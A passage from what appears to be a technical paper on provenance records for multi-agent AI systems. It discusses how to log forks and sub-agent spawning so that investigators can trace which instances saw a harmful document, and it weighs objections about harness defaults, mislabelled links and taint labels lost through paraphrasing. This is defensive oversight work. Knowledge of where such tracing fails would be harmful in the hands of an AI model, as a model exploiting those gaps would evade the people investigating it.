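The record now uses one event for both "copied from" and "started by", because the history value distinguishes them. It represents sharing as a list of who opened each object, so E can appear under store M without a parent. With a separate link from the refund to the approval at turn 15, a reader can answer all five questions from this record, although some answers still require reading the summary or a task message.

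### Objections to a richer record

One objection is that every harness will fill in the fields differently. Defaults make this worse. Codex copies the full history if the caller leaves out `fork_turns`, so a log of the call may contain no value. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, advises setting the value every time. A recorder can avoid this problem by saving what the new instance received instead of the arguments in the call. Chan and colleagues' subtraction method for system calls could be used to check the result by comparing a forked and an unforked run of the same agent.

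A second objection is that a detailed record can contain wrong details, as with the mislabelled fork. Storing each relation's origin, as Wang and colleagues propose, would reduce this risk. *ExecWeave* (2026) stores these origins for agent software, treating a shared request identifier as firm evidence and a match between events at run time as weaker evidence.

The last objection is that following every edge would flag too many agents. After one bad document, nearly every later instance in a busy project would be suspect. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same trade-off for memory. Marking everything from a session as untrusted misses nothing but makes most of the memory unusable, while marking single items is practical but misses some when the system misjudges where an item came from. Paraphrasing makes single items harder to follow, because labels can get lost when a model rewrites its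 input (*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, 2026). In the example, the edges would at least give an investigator a sensible order for checking the instances. B and C come first because they certainly had the guide's text, and then the investigator can search D's task message and A's summary for "seven days".
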